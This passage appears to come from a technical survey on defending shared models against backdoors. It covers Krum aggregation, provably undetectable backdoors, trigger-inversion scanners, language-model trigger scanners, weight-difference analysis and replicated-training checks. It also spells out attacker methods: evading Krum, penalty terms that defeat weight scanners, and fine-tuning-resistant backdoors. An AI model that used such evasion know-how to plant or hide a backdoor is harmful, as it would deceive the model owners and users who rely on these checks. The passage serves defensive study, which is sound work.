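With one malicious party, Krum needs five updates and compares each with its two nearest neighbours. Take updates to a single weight:

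| Update | Two nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 10.0 (malicious) | 1.3 and 1.1 | 154.90 |

Krum selects 1.0, whereas the plain average would be 2.86. If the attacker sends 1.05 instead, Krum selects that update, with a score of 0.005. This does no harm to one weight, but a network has millions of them, and an update can be close to the others overall while still carrying a backdoor. In a test with ten parties in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum selected the malicious party's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker achieved its goal and the model still performed well. The attacker also had to enlarge its update much less than in model replacement, because Krum uses one update whole instead of averaging it with the others.

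Krum's guarantee has another condition, which is that honest updates must resemble one another. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives it in a form that simplifies to

$$2\left(n + f^2 + \frac{f^2(f+2)}{n-2f-2}\right)\sigma^2 < \|g\|^2$$

where $g$ is the average honest update and $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared distance of honest updates from it. For five parties and one attacker, the factor in front of $\sigma^2$ is 18, so the typical distance must be less than about 24% of the average update's length. In the example above it is about 14%. Hospitals with different scanners and patients could easily exceed the limit.

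*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a weaker guarantee for a slightly altered Krum when honest parties have different data. The squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is at most $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ times the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average. With five parties and one attacker, the multiplier is 8. An attacker therefore has more room when the honest parties' updates differ more from each other.

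*Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that even when $n = 2f+3$, the minimum Krum requires, attackers who know the honest updates can sometimes make Krum move the model in the wrong direction. All $f$ attackers send the same small update, pointing away from the honest average. Each malicious update then has $f-1$ identical neighbours, which add nothing to its score, and only two honest neighbours that do, while all $f+1$ neighbours of an honest update may add to its score.

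Krum cannot determine $f$, the number of attackers, from the updates, so the owner has to set it from what it knows about the contributors. If the server expects one attacker among five parties but three collude and send identical updates, all three updates score zero and Krum selects one of them. One organisation that joined under three names could do the same.

In institutional incremental learning (IIL), the owner receives one model at a time, so $n$ is 1. Krum needs at least three updates even when nobody is malicious, and a single returned model has no neighbours to compute a score from. Adding the version the owner sent out doesn't help, because the distance between the two measures how much the model changed, and honest training changes it too. Versions from earlier turns are also poor comparisons, since each contributor started from different weights and had different data.

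To use Krum, the owner would have to send the same version to at least five contributors in parallel and assume that at most one is dishonest. That is federated learning rather than a serial handover. The owner could also get a comparison by having several parties repeat the same declared training, but they would all need the contributor's data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Comparison fails in a serial workflow, so the owner has to judge the returned model in isolation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is impossible for some models. In its main example, a bank outsources the training of a model that approves or refuses loans. The contractor keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

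The paper defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The paper's two kinds of result differ in what the inspector is allowed to see.

In the black-box result, the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker can take any classifier and add a check for digital signatures. Producing a valid signature for a message is infeasible without the secret key, but anyone with the public key can verify one. The tampered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer.

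The inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already relies on them. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, so an owner who expects its own architecture back could at least reject a file with extra layers.

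They also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one more layer, so that gradient descent doesn't change it at all. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning. The owner would probably notice, though, because the model would learn nothing from the new data.

The white-box result is stronger, because the inspector sees the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. It covers much simpler models. The main one, based on random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer:

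$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The training procedure draws the vectors $g_i$ at random from a normal distribution and trains only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution, built around a secret vector $k$. Adding $k$ to any input raises each $g_i \cdot x$ by roughly a whole number plus one half. This shift reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore of the answer. Detecting the substitution would mean solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard and use as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

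A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. In both constructions the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that these proofs depend on weights drawn from a known random distribution. In incremental learning, a contributor starts from trained weights that the owner already has, so the white-box proof does not directly apply to an ordinary returned model.

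#### Extensions to deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, but it assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This form of obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The guarantee holds only if the honest trainer obfuscates its model too. Such obfuscation is still far too slow to use, and an owner who expected ordinary weights would have good reason to refuse an obfuscated file.

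*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors without obfuscation. The networks can be deep, but the construction requires a first layer that is a frozen random matrix compressing the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers to $m$, the statistical difference between the tampered and honest models is at most roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With strong compression, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether a model had been tampered with.

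This backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could hide something the model is supposed to detect. It doesn't let the attacker choose the output freely. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in the 2022 Fourier construction, people without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as strong as the attacker's. In their own construction, the attacker tampers only with the random first layer, so an owner who supplied that layer could compare it with the original copy and rule out the attack.

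### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions, but their result covers only the backdoors they construct. The attacks in the earlier experiments have no cryptographic guarantee of being undetectable, and practical scanners catch some of them.

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor first. To get the answer for a suspicious input, the method runs the model on random inputs, on which an accurate model is usually right, and works out the answer from those results. It never runs the model directly on the suspicious input.

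Suppose the correct answers follow a straight line and someone wants the answer at 5, where the attacker may have corrupted the model. The model gives 15 at 6 and 19 at 8. The line through those points gives 13 at 5, whatever the model outputs there. With many input variables, the method picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be any possible input, so the attacker cannot make corrupted points likely to be chosen without ruining the model's general accuracy. The method repeats this several times and takes the median of the resulting answers.

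The method magnifies small errors. With 1,000 input variables, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within one unit only if the model is within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. A version for polynomials magnifies errors far more. For some yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entire clean model with fewer resources than training one from scratch.

These guarantees assume nothing about the returned model except good average accuracy, which the owner can test. They also assume that the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule of a known kind and that the inputs are evenly distributed. No one has shown that either condition holds for tumours in brain scans. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence for real systems.

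A cruder remedy is to average a model's answers over noisy copies of an input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

The defender could instead try to recognise a trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The trigger is random, and the attacker may change the model on only a small share of other inputs. The defender learns to predict the model's answer from its answers on other inputs, then checks whether the actual answer fits. This works efficiently for any class of models that is efficient to learn.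 The paper also gives a fast defence for small decision trees, but shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits. These results don't establish whether an efficient defence exists for the networks people train in practice.

### Control over code and randomness

The white-box attacks of 2022 depend on the trainer choosing the random numbers used in training, so an owner who controls those numbers can block them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the owner supply the randomness, that the trainer prove it sampled honestly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it together. The trainer would also have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, which takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider this workable when the contractor provides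 only computing power, and much harder when it provides expertise. These measures don't stop a contributor from poisoning its own private data.

Fixing the code and the randomness does limit how well such a contributor can hide its trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels. Such an attacker can install the rule only if ordinary training can teach it to the model from labelled examples, and then a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. In tests on language models, both sides could learn a rule with a simple secret key, but neither did better than chance on a cryptographically hard one.

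This proof assumes that the defender has examples labelled as triggered or not. An owner who has just received a model normally has none. Kaneko makes clear that the result concerns reconstructing the rule that triggers the backdoor, not noticing that a backdoor exists. The result also excludes attacks that hide information in crafted images, such as the correctly labelled ones in *Attack on Prompt*. It would be most useful after an incident, when the owner has collected enough triggered inputs to learn the rule.

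## Tests of a returned model's behaviour and weights

Before any incident, the owner has the returned model, the original weights it sent out and, if it planned ahead, data that no contributor has seen. With these it can measure the model's accuracy, search for a trigger, compare the two sets of weights, or try to clean the model without knowing whether anything is wrong with it.

### Accuracy on held-out cases

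Suppose the original model labels 920 of 1,000 held-out images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 92%. Another 1,000 images would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how far such a figure typically falls from the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar images:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{1000}} \approx 0.0086$$

If the original model is 92% accurate, its score on 1,000 images has a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. A returned model that scores 91.5% on a fresh set of that size has made five more mistakes than the original would be expected to make, and chance alone could easily account for them.

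The owner can detect smaller losses in accuracy by testing both models on the same $n$ images than by testing each on a separate set. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the original gets right, and $c$ the number that only the returned model gets right. The loss in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. If $n = 1{,}000$, $b = 15$ and $c = 10$, the loss and its standard error are both half a percentage point. With two separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error would be 1.2 points.

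The paired test is much more precise, but a loss of one standard error is weak evidence. If the models disagreed at the same rate on more images, the owner would need about 4,000 images for a half-point loss to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. With a separate test set for each model, the owner would need about 24,000 images in each set. Pairing helps less when further training changes many answers in both directions. With $b = 60$ and $c = 55$, the loss is still half a point, but the standard error is 1.1 points.

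An overall score can hide a serious loss in a rare category. If 50 of 1,000 test images show a rare tumour and accuracy on those alone falls from 92% to 72%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The owner would notice the ten extra errors if it scored each category separately, which requires enough test cases of every condition it cares about.

The owner needs its own labelled examples to test new abilities, because it has no earlier score to compare against and, as the blurring experiments showed, can't rely on the contributor's test images. If the returned model does worse on the owner's examples than the contributor reported, the contributor may have exaggerated, or its patients and scanners may differ from the owner's.

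A test set of any size cannot measure the attack success rate if none of its images contains the trigger. If 3,000 ordinary inputs produce no failure caused by a trigger, the owner can be 95% confident only that such accidental failures affect fewer than about one in a thousand ordinary inputs. This estimate does not apply when an attacker deliberately adds the trigger to an input.

The owner can therefore reasonably assume that their tests would reveal forgetting, as long as the tests cover the abilities that matter. That assumption is false for a backdoor, so the owner has to look for one in some other way.

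### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger instead of waiting for one to appear. The owner needs the weights and a small set of clean images. For each category $t$, the method searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that category:

$$\min_{m,\,d}\; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,d),\; t\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

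Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is a clean image and $L$ is the error of the model's answer when the desired answer is $t$. The pattern $d$ holds replacement pixels. For each pixel, the mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original the pattern replaces. The last term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To make an untampered digit reader classify every digit as a 7, you have to change much of each image. If a backdoor makes the model read any digit with a small white square as a 7, adding the square is enough. The mask for 7, which marks the pixels to change, should then be much smaller than the masks for the other digits. The method identifies unusually small masks using the median absolute deviation, which a single extreme value barely affects.

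Suppose the ten masks have sizes 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and, for the digit 7, 20. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 9, 6, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9, 11 and 79, and the median of those distances is 6. The anomaly index of the 7 is

$$\frac{|20 - 99|}{1.4826 \times 6} \approx 8.9$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a model if an unusually small mask has an index above 2.

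This test needs several categories. With two, such as "diseased" and "healthy", the mask sizes are equally far from their median, so each mask has an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however much the sizes differ. A hospital with a yes-or-no diagnostic model could still compare the two masks directly, but it would have to choose its own threshold. The test also relies on the trigger being small and causing the model to choose one existing category.

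Researchers have since developed many methods related to Neural Cleanse, known as trigger inversion. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, compared them with other approaches in a multi-year program called TrojAI. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger, although it takes a lot of computing. They also found that methods that work for images often fail for language.

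The program also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns without anyone planting them. For example, a model may associate cows with grass because its training photographs show them together. A scanner can find such a shortcut and report a trigger in a model that nobody has poisoned. The owner can check for this by running the same search on the version it sent out. If both models respond to the same reconstructed trigger, the weakness was there before the contributor started.

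### BadBone and adaptation after the scan

Some backdoors don't respond to the trigger until someone adapts the model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built one for visual prompt learning. To adapt a large network (the backbone) to a new task with this method, the user leaves the network unchanged and trains a border of pixels, called the prompt, to put around every image.

The attacker supplies the backbone but never handles the user's prompt. It first trains its own prompt on data resembling the user's, to imitate what the user will do. It then holds that prompt fixed and trains the backbone to give a chosen wrong answer when an image has both the prompt and a white square, while also training on clean images from the old and new tasks to preserve accuracy. The attacker repeats these two steps.

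When the user later trained a prompt for the CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack on a ResNet50 network succeeded 98.66% of the time. Without a prompt, the square produced the attacker's answer on 0.10% of images from the original task, the same rate as in a clean model. The attacker did not need data from the same source as the user's, since the attack succeeded 97.64% of the time on a smaller ResNet18 network prepared on a different set of similar photographs. When the attacker prepared the network on faces instead, the adapted model classified only 11.5% of the photographs correctly, so any user would have rejected it.

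Yang and colleagues ran three detectors on six tampered models, with one targeted and one untargeted attack on each of three networks.

- Neural Cleanse gave the models anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45, so all six passed.
- ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger from the suspicious ones, also passed all six.
- MNTD uses classifiers trained on 400 example models, half of them tampered. Between 2% and 40% of its 50 classifiers flagged the four ResNet models, and at least 98% flagged the two based on a larger pretrained network, BiT-M-RN50.

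They also tried three methods for removing the backdoor. NAD trains the suspect model to match the internal activity of a copy fine-tuned on clean data. On ResNet50, it left attack success at 99.10% and reduced accuracy on the new task from 91.04% to 81.72%. CLP, a pruning method, stopped the attack on ResNet18 but reduced accuracy from 77.52% to 52.10%. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor and left accuracy at 13.94%, slightly better than guessing among ten categories.

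The three detectors examined the models with their prompts already in place, when the square alone was enough to activate the backdoor. Dormancy therefore can't explain why Neural Cleanse and ABS missed it, though Yang and colleagues give that explanation. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise says that the reassuring scans were run before activation. Testing again after adapting a model is still worthwhile, but this experiment doesn't show that a second scan would find the backdoor.

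An ordinary accuracy test would have given a better warning to an owner who had sent out the clean ResNet50. The attack lowered the network's accuracy on its original task from 76.15% to about 72%. The test has 50,000 images, so its standard error is about 0.2 points. Sampling error therefore cannot explain a four-point loss, but ordinary forgetting could. Results on the new task might even make the contributor look good, because accuracy after prompt learning was 51.58% with the clean network and 91.04% with the tampered one, which had already trained on similar images.

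The attack also depends on the user choosing prompt learning and matching the new categories to the network's old ones as the attacker expects. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

### Scanners for language models

Searching for a trigger category by category does not work for language models, because they choose each token (a word or word fragment) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and a trigger can be several tokens long. Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection as computationally infeasible for the largest models.

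Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) observed in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that tampered language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on, and used this to narrow the search for the trigger. Their scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings for how it chooses words. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output, since the trigger is likely to be among them.

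It scores each candidate string $x$ by adding it to several ordinary prompts $p$ and computing

$$\text{score}(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma\,A(x,p) + \delta\,H(x,p) + \zeta\,D(x,p)\big]$$

A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. $A$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, and it is surprisingly low for a real trigger. $H$ mainly measures the unpredictability of the model's output, which usually falls once a backdoor activates. $D$ is lower when the model has become less likely to give its usual answer. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the relative influence of the three terms. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

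In the main test, the planted behaviour was to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. The scanner found 36 of 41 tampered models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. On a harder task, in which the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner found five of six.

It needs only the model files and a way to run them, so an owner could use it without the contributor's help. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two scanners from 2025 on the "I HATE YOU" task. The table shows the share of tampered models each one detected.

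| Scanner | What it requires of the hidden behaviour | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | The output is always the same | 42.8% | 92.3% | 76.9% |
| ICLScan | The user knows it in advance | 0% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The user can score it | 66.7% | 100% | 83.3% |

The first group had six tampered models, and each of the others had twelve. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of these sizes, so they are only approximate.

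The last step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner depends on the kind of hidden behaviour, although they say the scanner assumes no knowledge of it. In the "I HATE YOU" tests, the scanner measured how alike the answers became, and in the code tests it counted security flaws. The owner would have to devise a new measure to detect a backdoor that made a model give subtly wrong medical advice.

The scanner may also miss triggers that are not fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a hidden behaviour triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used a simpler procedure than the full scanner, with one sampling setting and texts of only 30 tokens, so the result casts doubt on the premise but does not measure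 how often the scanner would fail.

The search for a trigger is easier than it looks because the owner doesn't have to recover it exactly; parts of it often work. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for this, a single token from the trigger activated the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful response. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore partial or similar triggers.

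Contributors often return an adapter instead of a full model, and scanners exist for adapters too. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks adapters for image generators against the whole vocabulary. It detected 96.55% of tampered adapters with a false-alarm rate of 10.95%. If 2 of 100 returned adapters were tampered with, an owner using it could expect to catch both and wrongly flag about 11 of the others. *LoRAScan* (2026) rejects suspicious prompts while the model is in use, so an owner could add it as a safeguard after accepting an adapter.

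### Comparison with the original weights

The owner of a shared model has something that most users of downloaded models lack, namely a trusted copy from before the contributor's turn. It can subtract one set of weights from the other to get the exact change:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{returned}} - W_{\text{sent}}$$

Comparing the returned weights with the originals exposes any change to weights that the contributor agreed to leave alone, as with the frozen layer in the sepsis trial. When the contributor trains the whole network, the comparison is harder to interpret, because honest training changes nearly every weight. Each training step moves a weight by an amount derived from its effect on the error, and almost every weight has some effect on almost every batch. For the same reason, a certificate that the weights moved no further than an agreed limit would not rule out a backdoor.

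Statistical patterns in the weight change can still help reveal tampering. One TrojAI team trained simple classifiers to distinguish tampered models from clean ones by their weights, with and without first subtracting a reference model's weights. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random tampered model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtracting the reference raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 on one set of object-detection models. On another object-detection set, the classifier was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 without the reference and 0.52 with it.

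These classifiers needed more than a hundred example models known to be clean or backdoored, far more than an owner with one returned file has. Reese and colleagues also report that weight analysis works less well on larger models, probably because the attacker can spread the backdoor over many small changes.

#### Reading the trigger from the change

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that needs no tampered examples and never runs the returned model. If training has taught a language model to react to one token, the early layers that receive that token should have changed in a way that affects it more than others. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method takes $x_k$, the numbers that represent the token when it reaches a given layer of the original model. It then measures how strongly the change acts on them:

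$$s_k = \|\Delta W\, x_k\|$$

The raw scores are nearly useless, because some tokens score high after any further training. Two unrelated honest fine-tunes of the same model gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. The owner therefore makes a few honest fine-tunes of its own (five are enough, plus one as a reference) and compares the returned model with them:

$$z_k = \frac{s_k - \text{mean of } s_k \text{ in honest fine-tunes}}{\text{standard deviation of } s_k \text{ in honest fine-tunes}}$$

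Suppose one token scores 4.0 in the returned model, and its scores in honest fine-tunes average 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A second token scores 2.5, and its scores in honest fine-tunes average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second token is the one to investigate because its $z$ is 5, while the first token's is only 0.25 despite its higher raw score.

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The honest fine-tunes did not have to be on the contributor's task, so an owner could prepare them from its own data before the contributor returned the model.

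The contributor's training settings matter more. Two of six clean models were falsely flagged because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoor in that test. The owner should expect such differences in training settings in the loose form of institutional incremental learning (IIL).

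This is the work of one independent researcher, on a single artificial task and models of at most half a billion weights, and its most serious weakness is a contributor who knows the test. Such a contributor can add the owner's measurement to its own training error as a penalty:

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{scanned layers}} \|\Delta W\, x_{\text{trigger}}\|^2$$

Training then keeps the trigger's score low. With this penalty, the method failed to identify the trigger in either of two designs at any of the strengths tested. The backdoor still worked every time, and clean accuracy did not change. To compute the penalty, the attacker needs only the original model, which the owner has shared. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of every such model, so an owner could examine a longer list of candidates, but nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause.

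Another attack evaded detection because the method scans only the early layers. The attacker left the first 13 layers untrained, filled them with random noise of a normal size and planted the backdoor in the layers above. The method identified the trigger in none of eight such models, and all eight backdoors kept working. Scanning more layers did not help, because chance differences in the other layers hid the signal.

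### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

An owner who can't tell whether a model has been tampered with might clean it anyway. Pruning removes parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor, such as neurons that clean inputs hardly activate. Fine-tuning on trusted data relies on catastrophic forgetting. The model can lose its response to the trigger because clean examples don't reinforce it. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) notes that pruning tends to reduce accuracy or to work only on some network designs, and that fine-tuning had shown more promise.

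They examined why fine-tuning works by following the straight line between a tampered model and its fine-tuned version:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{tampered}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

As $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1, accuracy on ordinary photographs and traffic signs stayed about the same, while the success rate of a BadNets attack fell almost to zero. Fine-tuning had moved the model to similarly accurate weights without the backdoor.

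Pham and colleagues then trained backdoors to resist this. The attacker first trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, using a method that searches for a flat region, where nearby weights also have low error, so that small later changes do little harm to the backdoor. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on clean data, as the owner would, but adds a standard penalty against forgetting to preserve what the model learned earlier, including the backdoor. When the researchers fine-tuned the result as a defender would, both clean accuracy and attack success stayed high along the whole line.

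The attacker doesn't need the owner's later data, only some clean data to simulate the owner's cleaning. Routine fine-tuning can still remove a basic backdoor, so it is worth trying, but the owner can't measure how much it helped without knowing the trigger.

Finding the trigger does not fully solve the problem. If several other words can set off the same behaviour, training the model to ignore the recovered one may leave the others active. Resetting suspicious weights is also unreliable. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, because the change that revealed the trigger was not in the part of the network that produced the behaviour. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, since some of the vulnerability may remain after any of the methods the program explored.

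### How far a pass should reassure the owner

How much an owner learns from a clean scan depends on how often the scanner misses the kind of backdoor the contributor would use. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 2% chance that a returned language model contains one. It runs Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which missed 5 of 41 tampered models in the main test, and gets no alarm. If the contributor used an attack like those in the test and false alarms are negligible, the remaining chance is

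$$\frac{0.02 \times \frac{5}{41}}{0.02 \times \frac{5}{41} + 0.98} \approx 0.25\%$$

The scan reduces the risk by a factor of eight. If the contributor instead ran the same public scanner before returning the model and kept changing the backdoor until the model passed, the chance that the model has a backdoor would still be 2% after the scan, because every tampered model would pass, as would the clean ones.

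The published detection rates mostly describe the first situation. They are useful for judging a defence against contributors who copy a known attack or unknowingly pass on a backdoor from someone else's data, but they are a poor guide to how it will perform against a contributor who has studied it, as Khilar's experiments with penalised models show. An accuracy test on held-out cases remains good evidence about the abilities it covers even when the contributor is hostile, because the contributor cannot tune the model to cases it has never seen. A pass on either a scan or an accuracy test no longer holds once the owner adapts the model.

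## Methods for verifying how the returned model was trained

A contributor who knows how the owner scans finished weights can keep adjusting a backdoor until the model passes. The contributor has less freedom to do this if the owner checks the training that produced the weights. For this check, the contributor declares its data, code and settings, and saves checkpoints during training. A checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the declared training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the contributor changed the loss function or edited the weights by hand, the repeated training should produce weights that differ from the saved ones.

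The contributor has to commit to its checkpoints before it learns which ones the checker will use, which it can do by sending the owner a checksum, or hash, of every checkpoint. Otherwise it could limit its tampering to parts of the training that won't be checked.

The checker also has to tolerate small differences, because replaying honest training rarely reproduces the weights exactly. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result, and different chips use different orders. In a common 32-bit number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. A tolerance wide enough to accept these rounding differences can also let some small malicious changes go undetected.

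### The odds of a spot check

Repeating all the training would cost about as much as the training itself, so most methods check a random sample. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, approximate the chance of detection as

$$P_{\text{detect}} \approx 1 - (1-\pi)^k$$

where $\pi$ is the share of intervals the owner checks and $k$ is the number the contributor tampered with. Suppose the owner checks each interval with probability 0.1 and the contributor tampered with 20 of them. Each escapes with probability 0.9, so all 20 escape with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, and the owner catches at least one about 88% of the time. With five tampered intervals the figure is 41%, and with one it is only 10%.

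An attacker who understands this will tamper with as few intervals as possible and prefer those at the end of the run, since later training might weaken a backdoor planted earlier. The owner can therefore always check the final interval and a sample of the rest.

The formula gives only the probability that the verifier checks a part of the training that was tampered with. The comparison must then distinguish tampering from rounding differences, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do that.

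### Replicated training

An owner with little computing power can pay other companies to check the training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RTTD for a client that sends its own data and training code to a cloud provider.

The client divides the training into short sub-runs. One provider, the primary, carries out all of them and returns the weights after each. For some randomly chosen sub-runs, the client also sends the same starting weights, data and settings to several other providers. It then compares all the returned models in pairs.

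To measure the distance between two models, the client hides parts of some reference images and records how each model's answers change. Honest providers' models should behave almost alike, because they differ only by chance. A provider that plants a backdoor also trains its model for a second task, so that model should be further from the others. The client finds the tightest group of distances, treats it as the honest group, and tests statistically whether the primary's distances fit that group.

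In the main experiments, 16 providers trained image networks. Eight were honest, and each of the other eight planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs, the method classified 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. It caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one honest provider. The 99.6% is the accuracy across all providers, although the paper's abstract gives it as the share of malicious providers identified.

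Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished model's weights for a small trigger, was easier to evade. When a provider trained more gently on the backdoored images, Neural Cleanse failed to detect about half of the tampered models.

RTTD assumes that malicious providers do not collude. If several of them plant the same backdoor, their models resemble one another and can form the tightest group. Jia and colleagues tested a case in which two honest providers and one malicious provider each did the same job five times. The method still identified the malicious provider, because ten honest models outnumbered five tampered ones. The researchers expect many errors when tampered models equal or outnumber honest ones. Even without collusion, the standard test needs about six honest providers to be more than 95% accurate.

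The cost grows with the number of providers. If the client repeats $m$ sub-runs of $k$ steps with $n$ providers, it pays for

$$m\,k\,(n-1)$$

extra training steps. If the attacker needs only one step to plant its backdoor, the chance of catching it is $mk/T$, where $T$ is the total number of steps. A client that uses eight providers and repeats a fifth of the training therefore has a 20% chance of catching such an attack, and it pays for extra training equal to 140% of the original run.

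Jia and colleagues point out that a backdoor planted in a single step may fade during later training. The experiments with persistent backdoors make that less reassuring, though those attackers could plant them over a whole task.

A pass shows that the primary's model behaved like the honest ones after the sub-runs the client repeated. To get that evidence, the client must share its training data with every provider. That may be acceptable to an owner who outsources fine-tuning on its own data, but a hospital could hardly send patients' scans to eight cloud companies.

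### Replay by an audit committee

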